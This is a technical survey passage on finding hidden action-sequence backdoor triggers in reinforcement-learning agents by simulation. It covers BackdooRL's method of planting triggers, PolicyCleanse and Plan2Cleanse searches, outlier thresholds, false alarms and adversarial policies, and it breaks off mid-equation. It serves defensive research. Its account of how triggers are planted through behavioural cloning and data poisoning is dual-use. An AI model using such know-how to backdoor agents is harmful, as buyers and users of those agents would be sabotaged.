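# Finding hidden action-sequence triggers in reinforcement-learning agents through simulation alone

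## The agent, the trigger and the defender

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. A backdoor, or Trojan, is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in an agent. The resulting Trojan agent performs normally until a particular signal, the trigger, appears, and then it fails. The idea comes from image recognition. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built classifiers that did as well as the best ordinary ones on a user's own test images but misbehaved on inputs chosen by the attacker.

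When several agents share an environment, the trigger can be something another agent does. For example, a rival robot stands still for a couple of dozen simulation steps, or bends its left arm, and the agent facing it falls over. To check an agent for such a backdoor without reading its internal parameters, a defender has to run it in a simulator, try out movements in front of it and watch for a collapse. This is difficult because the possible movements are practically endless, and because ordinary agents also lose many games, so a loss alone is not proof of a backdoor.

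### A race between two humanoids

*Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) introduced the handful of simulated games used in most experiments on this problem. In one, Run to Goal, two robots face each other on a flat field, and each has to reach a finish line on the opposite side. The first to arrive receives a reward of +1000 and the other receives −1000. If neither arrives, both receive −1000. The robots have one of two bodies, a humanoid with 17 motor-driven joints or a four-legged "ant" with 8. The physics simulator MuJoCo computes how they move, collide and fall.

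The race advances in steps, each one tick of the simulator. At every step a humanoid receives an observation, which consists of the angles and velocities of its own joints, the forces on its body, and the relative position and joint angles of its opponent. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022), the first paper on detecting backdoors in these games, gives the size of this observation as 380 numbers. The humanoid responds with an action, 17 numbers that drive its joints. Its policy is the rule that chooses an action from its observation, and from its memory if it has one. Here the policy is a neural network that supplies the centre of a bell curve for each joint. The humanoid's action is drawn at random from those curves, so it may move slightly differently when it meets the same situation twice.

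A robot that cannot yet stand learns little from a reward given only at the end of a race. Bansal and colleagues therefore added smaller rewards at every step and reduced them to zero over the first 500 training iterations (updates of the network). A humanoid earned reward for forward speed and was penalized for effort, hard impacts and its remaining distance from the finish line. It also received +5 for each step with its body above a set height and −5 for each step below it. These rewards are still useful for testing a trained agent because they drop as soon as the agent falls, while the result of the race comes only at the end.

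The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, with later rewards discounted:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Bansal and colleagues set the discount factor γ at 0.995, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 61% as much as an immediate one. A rollout is one simulated run of the agent from a start state to a cut-off, and an episode is a whole game. A single number, the seed, determines the simulator's random choices, such as the starting positions. Guo and colleagues keep the seed fixed within each search because the starting state can affect whether a backdoor activates.

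In mathematical terms the race is a two-player Markov game. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions for each player, a reward function for each player, and a transition function T that gives the probabilities of the next state from the present state and both players' actions. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, point out what happens when one player's policy no longer changes. The game shrinks to a problem for a single player, the opponent, with the transition function

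$$T_{\text{opp}}(s, a_{\text{opp}}) = T(s, a_{\text{opp}}, a_{\text{agent}}), \quad a_{\text{agent}} \sim \pi_{\text{agent}}(\cdot \mid s)$$

For the opponent, the frozen agent is now part of the environment, like gravity and friction. T_opp includes the agent's unknown responses, so even someone who knows the physics perfectly can learn about T_opp only by playing. Treating the agent as part of the environment reduces the search for a trigger to a one-player problem of finding opponent actions that make the agent fail, so any method for solving one-player problems is a candidate.

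### A policy in two parts

On paper a Trojan agent follows one policy that consists of two:

$$\pi_{\text{Trojan}} = \tau\,\pi_{\text{fail}} + (1-\tau)\,\pi_{\text{win}}$$

The switch τ is 1 once the trigger has appeared and 0 before that. The winning policy plays the game properly. The failing policy loses it. The difficulty of detection lies in finding out what turns τ from 0 to 1.

The earliest work on such agents used a simple trigger. In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) planted backdoors in agents that played Atari video games, using a 3-by-3-pixel square in the upper left corner of the latest frame as the trigger. During training, they stamped the square onto a few frames and set the reward to +1 for the action they wanted and −1 for any other. Tampering with 0.025% of the training states was enough to plant the backdoor. The trigger works within a single frame, and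 the attacker writes it directly into the agent's observation.

An opponent in Run to Goal can change what the other humanoid observes only by moving its own body, within the limits of the physics. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian, who can step into view of a self-driving car's camera but cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. A trigger in this setting therefore has to be something the opponent does over time. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes instant triggers, such as the patch, from sequential triggers, which extend over several steps. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026), a search method, treats the patch as a sequential trigger of length one, where the opponent's "action" is the choice of where to put it.

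The triggers share a formal definition but differ greatly in size. Guo and colleagues use a default trigger of 25 steps. For a humanoid with 17 joints, that is 425 continuous values, and the defender does not know the trigger's length in advance. A sequential trigger also leaves nothing visible in the scene once it ends. The opponent goes back to running normally, and whether the agent is now "triggered" depends on what happened earlier. Chen and colleagues represent this in their formal model by dividing the states into normal and triggered ones. A real Trojan agent stores this information in its network's memory, which makes some searches more demanding.

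### How BackdooRL plants the trigger

In *BACKDOORL*, Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) planted the first backdoor that an opponent can trigger with its own actions in a competitive game. Later papers spell the attack BackdooRL. Most of the agents used to test the search methods come from this work.

The attacker begins with the failing policy. Wang and colleagues freeze the other player and train an agent to minimise its return where training would normally maximise it. They also charge a constant penalty c, a negative number, for every step that passes, so the quantity to maximise is

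$$\sum_t \gamma^t \,(c - R_1)$$

where R₁ is the agent's ordinary reward. The penalty makes it worthwhile to fail soon. Speed matters because of the kind of network that comes next, an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a memory from step to step. The opponent shows the trigger briefly, to avoid notice, and then stops. The memory of it fades over some hundreds of steps, so the agent has to be beaten before the effect wears off.

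An agent that does nothing loses slowly. An ant that stands still, for example, blocks its opponent's path, and the opponent needs many steps to get round it. Wang and colleagues compared their failing policies with a dummy that takes no action. The running ants failed after 223 steps on average, compared with 266 for the dummy, and the running humanoids after 54, compared with 110. Across the four games, the failing policies took 12% to 51% fewer steps to lose than the dummy.

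The attacker could now write a program with an explicit switch between the two policies, but a user who read the code would spot it. Wang and colleagues use the switch only to produce examples. They record games between the switched agent and an opponent that performs the trigger with a set probability and otherwise plays to win. The agent fails in games where the trigger appears and plays normally in the rest. A single LSTM then learns to imitate the recorded actions (behavioural cloning), and nothing in the finished network looks like a switch. The switched agent had a flag that marked when the trigger had occurred, but the recordings omit it, so the LSTM can reproduce the behaviour only by recognising the trigger in the opponent's movements.

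In the main experiments, the trigger was standing still, usually at the start of the game. In sumo, where two humanoids wrestle on a round platform and must make contact to win, the trigger came about 60 steps in. Wang and colleagues report that human viewers could not detect it. Other movements also worked. The running humanoids won 4.0% of their games when the opponent bent its left arm and 2.9% when it shifted to the left. The attacker can therefore choose the movement, and a defender who tested only for standing still would miss triggers that use other movements.

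The attacker also chooses the trigger's length. The running humanoids still won 11.2% of games after a five-step trigger, but none after a trigger of 30 steps or more. The ants were less affected, winning 40.9% of games after a five-step trigger and 5.0% after a 100-step one. Guo and colleagues report that a 40-step sequence was the most effective against ants trained with the default 25-step trigger.

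### What the trigger does to the results

Wang and colleagues played 1,000 games for each condition. Besides Run to Goal and sumo, they used You Shall Not Pass, in which one humanoid runs for a line and the other tries to block it, so ties are impossible. The table shows the Trojan agent's results, with an ordinary agent's win rate in the last column.

| Game | Wins, no trigger | Wins, trigger shown | Ties, without and with trigger | Defeats, without and with trigger | Wins, ordinary agent |
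|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 49.9% | 23.8% | 5.1%, 2.4% | 45.0%, 73.8% | 51.0% |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 47.1% | 9.9% | 0.7%, 69.3% | 52.2%, 20.8% | 47.4% |
| You Shall Not Pass (humanoids) | 49.9% | 17.0% | 0.0%, 0.0% | 50.1%, 83.0% | 49.5% |
| Sumo (humanoids) | 28.1% | 10.9% | 42.2%, 54.7% | 29.7%, 34.4% | 35.5% |

Without the trigger, the Trojan agents' win rates are within about a percentage point of ordinary agents' in three of the four games, so a buyer who tested them by counting wins would notice nothing. In Sumo, the fourth, the gap is more than seven points. When the trigger appears, the Trojan agents' win rate falls by 17 to 37 points, the range given in Wang and colleagues' abstract.

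When the opponent showed the trigger, most of the running humanoids' lost wins became ties. Their defeats also fell, from 52.2% to 20.8%, although the paper reports that the failing rate rises by 4–33% and mentions no exception. A tie in this race means that neither robot reached its line, so the opponent that showed the trigger usually failed to finish as well, and the trigger would not help an attacker who wanted to win. It still harms the user, because in the original reward scheme a tie loses the agent 1000 points, the same as a defeat. A defender who counted only defeats, however, would have concluded that the trigger was good for this agent. The search methods avoid this mistake by using the target agent's own reward, with its sign reversed.

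The trigger is also only loosely linked to failure. An ant that has just observed the correct trigger still wins about one game in four, while one that has observed nothing unusual loses 45% of the time. A single game is therefore weak evidence for or against a backdoor, and weaker backdoors are even harder to tell from bad luck. In a separate test with the running ants, Wang and colleagues varied the share of poisoned examples in the training data. At 40%, the triggered ants won 26.0% of their games, but at 10% they won 44.2%, which is not far below normal play.

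The agent also responds to movements other than the exact trigger the attacker planted. When Guo and colleagues rebuilt the attack for sumo, the Trojan humanoids often fell when an opponent's movements merely differed from normal play, and even the actions of an untrained opponent could have the same effect. The researchers suspect that the agents had fitted too closely to normal opponents. A defender can therefore expose such an agent with a pseudo-trigger, a sequence that makes the agent fail without matching the planted one. However, a successful search may not reveal what the attacker planted.

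### Why further training is not enough

A user who suspects a backdoor can try to remove it by training the agent further on normal games. Wang and colleagues tested this by generating 1,000 normal episodes, training each Trojan agent on them for 200 epochs (passes through the data) and then showing it the trigger again. The win rate rose from 23.8% to 39.0% for the running ants, from 17.0% to 23.8% for the humanoids in You Shall Not Pass, and from 10.9% to 22.5% for the sumo wrestlers. It fell from 9.9% to 5.0% for the running humanoids. A further 500 epochs changed these figures by no more than about one percentage point.

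The agent did not return to its untriggered win rate in any game. Wang and colleagues conjecture that normal games almost never contain the trigger, so training on them strengthens the winning policy and leaves the failing one unchanged. If that is right, training on more normal games will not help. The user first has to find examples of the trigger, or of something that has the same effect, to train on. Guo and colleagues search for pseudo-triggers and then retrain the agent on games that include them.

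### What the defender has

Guo et al. and Chen et al. describe the defender's position in nearly the same terms. The defender can run the target agent (the agent under examination, whether or not it hides a trigger) in a simulator of its environment. In each rollout, the defender can observe the states, the agent's actions and the rewards. The defender also controls the opponent in the simulator and can make it perform any sequence of actions that its body allows, but cannot control the opponents that the agent will meet once it is in use.

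The target agent is frozen, meaning that its parameters do not change while the defender tests it. This matches practice in safety-critical systems, where Gleave and colleagues note that developers normally validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. They made the point about attackers, who can work with the same access. Their own attack used only actions sampled from the frozen agent, and it beat agents with no planted triggers.

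The defender cannot see the network's weights (its learned parameters) or its activations, and so cannot compute gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input alters the output. The defender also has no access to the training data, the training procedure or the value network, a second network that many training methods build alongside the policy to estimate the return from a given state. The defender therefore cannot use the value network to check whether the agent's expected return has dropped after a suspicious movement, and must instead let the game continue and add up the rewards.

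Several kinds of user are in this position or close to it. Wang and colleagues describe someone who outsources an agent's training or downloads a trained agent. Chen and colleagues add customers of services that accept queries and return actions, and users of models too large to inspect or retrain in practice. One of their test cases is a wireless network in which the agent assigns phones to base stations and sets transmission power. The attacker controls a single phone and feeds the agent a crafted series of signal measurements. The defender can simulate the network and choose what a phone reports, but cannot inspect the agent's internals.

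Among these users, the customer of a query service has no access to the policy's weights, so a search by simulation may be the only tool available. Someone who has downloaded the policy has the weights and can use other tools too, so they test it as a black box either by choice or because they don't know how to read the weights. Wang and colleagues assume the second reason. Their user can recognise a suspicious program structure but cannot find a backdoor in the parameters of a neural network.

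An agent still needs testing even if the defender knows and trusts whoever trained it. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack made when a supplier sources or packages a model. Because the attack alters the agent's weights after training is complete, a record of honest training would not reveal it. The attack also needs no training data.

### Levels of access

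The terms for these differences come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs for a system, query it and analyse the outputs. White-box access is full access to the system, including its weights, activations and gradients and the ability to fine-tune it. Grey-box access gives limited internal information, such as the probabilities from which the system samples its output. A fourth category, outside-the-box access, covers material surrounding the system, such as training data, source code and documentation.

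On this scale, the defender has black-box access to the agent but much fuller access to the game, because the states and rewards come from a simulator that the defender can inspect completely. Casper and colleagues' main argument is that black-box methods are unreliable for finding backdoors, because there are too many possible inputs to cover and testers have to rely on rules of thumb to choose which ones to try. The humanoid's 425 numbers illustrate the problem. But a reward at every step can show a tester which attempts are closer, provided that a partly correct sequence already does the agent some harm. If the backdoor has no effect until the whole sequence is in place, the reward gives no such guidance and the objection applies in full.

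Finding a trigger and repairing the agent can also require different levels of access. PolicyCleanse's search stage only runs the agent, and Guo and colleagues state that it does not require the policy's parameters. Its repair stage does require them, because it retrains the agent. Chen and colleagues list PolicyCleanse among the methods that need the model's parameters, which is true only of the repair stage. A customer of a query service could use the search but would then have to take the result to the supplier for repair.

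Many defences also need an agent, or a set of recorded games, that the defender knows to be clean. The usual scale of access does not cover this resource. The detector of Yu and colleagues, for example, measures how far the probabilities that an agent assigns to its possible actions stray from the average in clean runs, so it needs both grey-box access and a trusted reference. The buyer of a one-of-a-kind policy has no such reference and has to establish what is normal for that agent from its own games, including how often it falls over for reasons unrelated to a trigger.

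## How a failure is scored and told apart from chance or ordinary weakness

A defender has to decide how bad a result must be before it counts as a failure. Both Guo and colleagues and Chen and colleagues measure failure with the agent's own reward, its sign reversed. For a sequence of opponent actions a₁ to a_T, the score is

$$Q(a_{1:T}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\,(-R_t)\right]$$

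where R_t is the target agent's reward at step t. This is the negative of the return, so a high score means that the agent did badly, and a search for triggers looks for the highest score. The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over runs, which differ because the agent's actions are partly random.

In the humanoid race, the agent receives a reward of +5 for each step it stands and −5 for each step it lies on the ground. Ignoring discounting and other rewards, ten steps of standing add −50 to the score and ten steps on the ground add +50. The defender can compute this score without knowing what the attacker planted. But the score works only if the backdoor lowers the agent's reward, and Yu and colleagues warn that defences of this kind can miss backdoors that leave the rewards looking normal.

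### Waiting for the failure to show

A Trojan agent takes time to fail after it sees the trigger. Guo and colleagues ran a failing policy and a winning policy against an opponent that moved at random, and plotted their cumulative rewards. The rewards were hard to tell apart in the first steps and clearly different after about 40. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a paper on a defence that checks an agent step by step as it runs, reports that backdoored agents typically needed at least 7 bad steps in a row to fail an Atari game and at least 10 to fail a MuJoCo game.

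PolicyCleanse therefore splits each rollout into two phases. In the performing phase, the opponent acts for a fixed number of steps, 10 against humanoids and 40 against running ants. In the observing phase, the opponent stays passive for 50 more steps while the simulator adds up the target agent's rewards. PolicyCleanse then reverses the sign of this total and uses the result to decide whether an ant has failed.

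Guo and colleagues chose a wait of 50 steps by experiment. They searched 50 humanoid agents with 60 seeds each and counted an agent as caught if any seed produced a trigger. The share caught rose with the length of the wait and reached its maximum at 50 steps, and the result was the same for ants. A wait this short can be enough because BackdooRL's attacker trains the failing policy to lose quickly. The wait ends after 50 steps whether or not the race is over, so the defender has to recognise a failing ant from a shortfall in reward.

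The pause also helps to rule out the simple explanation that the agent is failing because the opponent is pushing or kicking it. The opponent has stopped moving by then, although its body may still be in the way.

Chen and colleagues add up the reward over the candidate sequence itself, which lasts up to 60 steps for ants and 10 for humanoids. They then replay the promising sequences to see whether the agent fails again.

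A backdoor that does less damage produces a lower score and is harder to find. Guo and colleagues tested this with Trojan agents that responded to the trigger by standing still or moving at random. These agents failed at most 39.4% of the time when controlling simulated ants and 75.9% when controlling humanoids, and the search found their triggers less often than those of agents trained to fail fast.

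### A threshold from the agent's own scores

For ants, both papers accept a sequence if its score is far enough outside the agent's usual range. They collect 500 reference scores from the target agent and set the threshold at

$$T = \text{median} + 4 \times 1.4826 \times \text{MAD}$$

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the reference scores from their own median. If the scores follow a normal distribution, multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives the standard deviation, so the rule amounts to four standard deviations worse than usual.

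Suppose nine reference runs score 8, 9, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12, 13 and 15. The median is 11. The sorted distances from it are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4, so their median, the MAD, is 1. The threshold is 11 + 4 × 1.4826 × 1, or about 16.9. A sequence that scores 16 is unusual but falls below the threshold, while one that scores 17 counts as a trigger.

The mean and standard deviation would be a poor choice here because a few failures among the reference runs can distort them. If the 15 in the example were 100, the median, the MAD and therefore the threshold would stay the same. But the mean would rise to about 20 and the standard deviation to about 28, so a threshold four standard deviations above the mean would exceed 130. The run that scored 100, an obvious failure, would then count as normal. The median and MAD remain reliable as long as failures make up well under half of the reference runs.

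The appendix to Plan2Cleanse states the rule in a confusing way. It defines an anomaly index as the score minus the median, divided by 1.4826 × MAD, and accepts a sequence if the index exceeds T. But the index has no units, while T is in units of reward. The sensible reading is that the index must exceed 4, which is the same rule as PolicyCleanse's and fits the appendix's own description of a 4-MAD outlier rule. Taken literally, the rule would require an index above 16.9 in the example, which means a score of about 36.

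### What the agent is compared with

To fill the reference set, Guo and colleagues run the target agent 500 times against an opponent that does nothing, while Chen and colleagues run it against 500 random action sequences.

Any active opponent may look harmful when compared with a passive one, since an opponent that moves can get in the agent's way. Comparing a candidate with random sequences is a stricter test, because the candidate has to do more harm than aimless movement. Random sequences could in principle set off the backdoor and contaminate the reference set, but this risk is small in the ant race. Chen and colleagues report that a purely random search, with up to 1,000 attempts per seed, found an ant trigger on 58.6% of seeds. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, about one in 1,100 would succeed, so a set of 500 random sequences would contain fewer than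 one trigger on average.

A more serious weakness of the passive opponent is that it can set off the backdoor itself. In the main BackdooRL experiments, the planted trigger was standing still. Against such an agent, a motionless opponent would trigger the backdoor in most of the reference runs, so the median would be a failing agent's score and the threshold would be too high to catch anything. Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each Trojan agent different, randomly chosen trigger actions. A defender who does not know the trigger can collect reference runs against both motionless and random opponents. An agent that does far worse against the motionless ones is already suspect, at least in some games. Gleave and colleagues found that a motionless opponent won less than 1% of games against untampered humanoids in You Shall Not Pass and sumo, but in a penalty shootout called Kick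 and Defend, motionless and random opponents won as many as 30% to 50%.

Outside the ant race, both groups mostly replace the outlier rule with an obvious failure event. A humanoid sequence counts if the agent falls, which Chen and colleagues detect as a sudden drop in the height of its centre of mass. In their wireless network, a sequence counts if the attacker's phone makes another phone lose a stable connection. These rules are easier to interpret than a reward threshold and need no reference set, but someone has to know in advance which kind of failure to check for. A backdoor that made a humanoid run slowly or in the wrong direction would not count.

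### Half a million chances to be unlucky

A threshold of four standard deviations is strict for a single test, since a normally distributed score exceeds it by chance only about 3.2 times in 100,000. But a search tests many sequences. Chen and colleagues evaluate each method on 500 seeds with up to 1,000 episodes per seed, for a total of up to 500,000 sequences. If the scores were independent draws from a normal distribution, about 16 of 500,000 would pass the threshold even for a clean agent. Guo and colleagues call an agent infected if the search finds at least one trigger, so on this calculation they would label almost every clean ant agent infected.

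The figure of 16 is sensitive to small errors in the standard deviation. An estimate from 500 runs by this method is typically off by about 5%, which changes the expected number of false alarms to about 7 or 36. Real scores also may not follow a normal distribution. If an ant occasionally tips over by itself, a cluster of very bad scores will lie far from the median and false alarms will be more frequent. The attempts are also not independent, because a search returns to sequences that scored well before, including those that did so by luck.

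To filter out chance failures, the defender replays each candidate sequence and keeps it only if the agent fails again. If the probability of passing by chance is 3.2 in 100,000, a single independent replay reduces the expected number of false alarms from 16 to about 0.0005. Chen and colleagues accept only sequences that reliably cause the failure when replayed.

Replaying the opponent's actions can help tell a trigger from chance only if the replay uses fresh randomness. Chance enters a rollout through the starting position, which the seed fixes, and through the agent's random draws at each step. If the simulator repeats all of these exactly, the agent will fall the same way every time, whether or not the opponent's movements contributed to the fall. The defender therefore needs to keep the opponent's actions fixed and let the agent sample its own actions again. Replaying the sequence from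 other starting positions is a harder test, which even a real trigger may fail.

### Checks on clean agents

The direct way to measure false alarms is to run the whole search on agents without a backdoor. Guo and colleagues did this with 200 benign agents, 50 for each of four combinations of game and body, and found no triggers. Chen and colleagues also found none when they ran their full procedure on benign models in every environment. Even with no false alarms among 200 agents, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence.

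That rate applies to agents like the ones tested. Guo and colleagues' benign agents differ from their Trojan agents in more than the backdoor. All the Trojan agents are LSTMs that learned by imitating recorded games. In Run to Goal and You Shall Not Pass, the benign agents are simple feedforward networks without memory, and they learned by playing. An honest supplier might well deliver an LSTM trained by imitation, and it could be brittle, like the sumo agents, because it had fitted too closely to normal opponents. A fair control would be an LSTM trained the same way on recordings without a trigger.

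Differences of this kind have caused false alarms elsewhere. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that reads the weights of language models, which the defender here cannot access. Its published threshold came from models trained with a single recipe. Two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate exceeded that threshold, scoring 1.05 and 1.06 times its value. Rescaling the measurements removed the false alarms. PolicyCleanse and Plan2Cleanse reduce this risk by taking the reference scores from the target agent itself, but their humanoid rule uses no reference scores, so it lacks this protection.

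Chen and colleagues also report a control in which a Trojan agent plays without any trigger. Normal play did not meet the acceptance rules in any of five settings, so there were no detections. This is an easier test to pass than a search on a clean agent, because a normal opponent does not search for ways to make the agent fail.

The benign check for Atari games is less clear-cut. The search paints over one cell of the screen at a time and records a vote for a cell if it is the only one that changes the agent's action. Under the written rule, a cell counts as a trigger if it has more votes than any other. On a benign agent, 18 of 1,000 frames produced a vote, and the leading cell had 9 of them. That cell would have counted as a trigger unless the other nine votes all went to one other cell. Chen and colleagues dismiss the result because the cell had no more than half the votes, and because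 9 votes in 1,000 frames is under 1%. The second reason is weak, since the square trigger in a real Trojan agent received only 14 votes in 1,000 frames. The first is better, because those 14 votes were 93% of the 15 recorded for that agent.

### When the reward is noisy or rare

A simulator's rewards may be inaccurate, so Chen and colleagues added zero-mean random noise to the reward at every step of the two races. They measured the trigger detection success rate (TDSR), which is the share of seeds on which the search finds a valid trigger. Over 30 seeds, the TDSR stayed largely the same as the noise increased.

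This is plausible because the noise partly cancels out when many steps are added together. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ per step, its total over ten steps has a standard deviation of only about 3.2σ. A fallen humanoid loses 10 points a step compared with a standing one, or 100 over ten steps. In the humanoid race, the noise can only misdirect the search, because the final decision depends on whether the agent fell.

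Even with strong noise, Plan2Cleanse produced no false positives in 100,000 evaluation episodes. The normal-distribution calculation predicts about three, and if that rate were right, the chance of seeing none would be about 4%. This is modest evidence that replay, or the shape of the real scores, keeps false positives below the calculated rate.

In a second test, Chen and colleagues removed every reward except the last one, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The TDSR still ended close to 1 for both ants and humanoids. This is surprisingly good because, with a reward only at the end, a search gets no signal when a sequence is partly right. This may be because these Trojan agents respond to many different movements, so a search can find one without much guidance.

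The outlier rule can fail when a game can end in only a few ways, so it is worth checking the median absolute deviation (MAD) before applying it. If more than half of the reference scores are identical, the MAD is zero. The threshold then drops to the median, and calculating the anomaly index requires dividing by zero. Counting wins and losses over repeated replays would be a safer test.

### Agents that fail without a backdoor

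A failure that recurs on replay is not due to chance, but it may still be a natural weakness, a sequence that defeats the agent even though nobody planted it. Research on adversarial policies, which are opponents trained to exploit one particular agent, has found many such weaknesses.

Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary for You Shall Not Pass against a frozen, untampered humanoid. The adversary lay contorted on the ground, never standing up, and won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for a normal opponent. In sumo, where a wrestler that falls loses at once, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One of the three agents it faced fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The adversary won 62% and 45% of games against the other two.

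These agents failed because of what they observed. When Gleave and colleagues replaced the opponent's position in the agent's observations with a fixed value, the agent in You Shall Not Pass won 99% of its games against the same adversary. A defender with a simulator can use this test to check whether an opponent is confusing the agent through its observations or physically obstructing it. The test does not distinguish a natural weakness from a planted trigger, though, because both work through the agent's observations.

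An opponent's strange behaviour is generally not enough to cause such a failure. In You Shall Not Pass and sumo, the random and motionless opponents behaved at least as strangely as the adversary but won under 1% of games. Most untampered agents cope with odd movements and lose only to movements optimised against them. A trigger search performs this kind of optimisation, so it is also well suited to finding natural weaknesses.

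How often it would do so depends on the agent and the game. The 86% comes from the best of five training runs. *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) repeated the attack with eight different initial states and found an average win rate of about 50%. Its improved method trains the opponent to change the agent's actions as much as possible while changing its observations as little as possible, and concentrates on the moments when the agent's decisions depend most on the opponent. This method reached about 60% in You Shall Not Pass and 100% in simulated Pong, where the older method reached 90%. Ants seem to be less vulnerable than humanoids. Gleave and colleagues' adversary did poorly against them in sumo, and the researchers attribute this to an ant opponent being able to influence fewer of the values in the agent's observation.

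Better training does not remove the problem. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Their adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary was otherwise so weak that amateurs could beat it. It won by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, because KataGo failed to notice the danger. Nobody had planted this weakness, and other Go programs had it too.

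Natural weaknesses can also survive retraining. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, put KataGo through nine rounds of training against successive adversaries. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used for the defended program, still won 81% of games against it, again by capturing a ring. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports that simple retraining gave poor protection in games with more than two parties. A defender therefore cannot conclude that a weakness was planted just because it resists retraining.

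Image recognition offers a closer parallel to triggers. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) looked for backdoors in classifiers trained on clean data by standard methods. For most kinds of planted trigger, the researchers found natural triggers of the same form, such as a small patch that consistently makes the classifier give the wrong answer. They attribute these to problems in how people assemble the data and train the models.

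### Comparing the found sequence with the planted one

Guo and colleagues anticipate the objection that PolicyCleanse might be finding natural weaknesses. They first reply that the search found nothing in the benign agents. If such sequences arose naturally from the game, the search should have found them in those agents too.

This reply can be checked in the game You Shall Not Pass, which both lines of research use. Guo and colleagues found no triggers in its benign agents, while Gleave and colleagues' adversarial opponent beat an untampered agent 86% of the time. The results are compatible because the attacks differ. Gleave's opponent trained for 20 million steps and acts throughout the game, whereas PolicyCleanse's opponent acts for 10 steps and must then stop. Guo and colleagues' result therefore applies to brief sequences and to searches of the same size. A defender who searches for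 longer, or allows the opponent more steps, is more likely to find natural weaknesses and has to repeat the check on benign agents with the same settings.

The second reply is that the found sequences resemble the planted ones. Guo and colleagues plot both with t-SNE, a technique that places similar items close together on a flat map. For humanoids, the pseudo-triggers lie close to the true trigger and away from normal movements. For running ants, the true trigger lies on the border between the pseudo-triggers and normal movements.

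For each environment, Chen and colleagues compare one true trigger, 100 sequences found by their search and 100 sequences from normal play by a clean model. The table shows the average L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between two sequences. The three wireless agents differ in how readily their backdoors respond to the trigger.

| Environment | True to found | True to benign | Found to benign |
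|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 4.5 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 8.9 | 12.7 | 14.8 |
| Wireless, high response | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Wireless, moderate response | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Wireless, minimal response | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

In every case, the found sequences are closer to the true trigger than normal play is, by about 30% for humanoids and 20% for ants. Two other distance measures give the same ranking. This makes it less likely that the search is finding unrelated failures.

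The distances do not fully support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the recovered triggers are clearly separate from "benign or adversarial trajectories", because they include no adversarial sequences from a clean agent and no random ones. Normal play is practised running, and two kinds of odd movement might both be far from it and somewhat nearer to each other without sharing a cause. The found humanoid sequences are also not very close to the true trigger. They are about 70% as far from it as normal play is. Random sequences that fail to activate the backdoor would be a more informative comparison. If they were just as near to the true trigger, the found sequences' resemblance to it would mean little.

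A real defender doesn't know the true trigger and so cannot make any of these comparisons, but can examine how the failure behaves, for example by letting the opponent return to normal play after the sequence ends. An agent without a memory responds only to what it observes now, so it should recover once it has regained its balance. An agent that keeps failing for many steps against a normal opponent is carrying something over in its memory, as BackdooRL's agents do. Such persistent failure would make a planted trigger more likely but would not prove one, because an honestly trained LSTM can also enter a bad internal state and stay in it.

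The origin of a failure may not matter much for safety, since a short sequence that reliably makes a robot fall is worth repairing whether someone planted it or it is an ordinary weakness. A buyer who wants to accuse the supplier of planting it needs other evidence, such as the training data or a second agent that someone else trained by the same method.

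## Searching by training an opponent

A defender who can measure the target agent's failure can search for a trigger with ordinary reinforcement learning, by training an opponent that is rewarded when the target fails. PolicyCleanse works this way. Its opponent acts only briefly, so it doesn't have to learn to play well, which takes a lot of practice in these games. The agents that Gleave and colleagues attacked, for example, had trained for 680 to 1,360 million steps.

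### One search, step by step

Guo and colleagues freeze the target agent and fix the seed, so that every rollout in a search begins from the same position. They then create a new opponent, a small memoryless neural network with the same kind of body and observations as the target agent.

In each iteration, the opponent acts for N steps (40 for ants, 10 for humanoids) and at every step receives the negative of the target agent's reward. After the 50-step wait, it receives the game's reward for winning if the target agent has failed, and the penalty for losing if not. In *Backdoor Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, an early version of the same paper, Guo, Li and Liu (2022) set these amounts at +1000 and −1000. The opponent's network is then updated before the next iteration.

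The update uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a training method from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO estimates whether each action led to more or less reward than expected and makes the better actions more likely. To discourage large changes in a single update, it removes the incentive to push the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one outside a set range, here 0.8 to 1.2.

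The whole search maximises one quantity:

$$\max_{\theta_S}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\;\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} -\gamma^{t} R_T^{(t)} \;+\; \gamma^{N} R_S^{(N)}\right]$$

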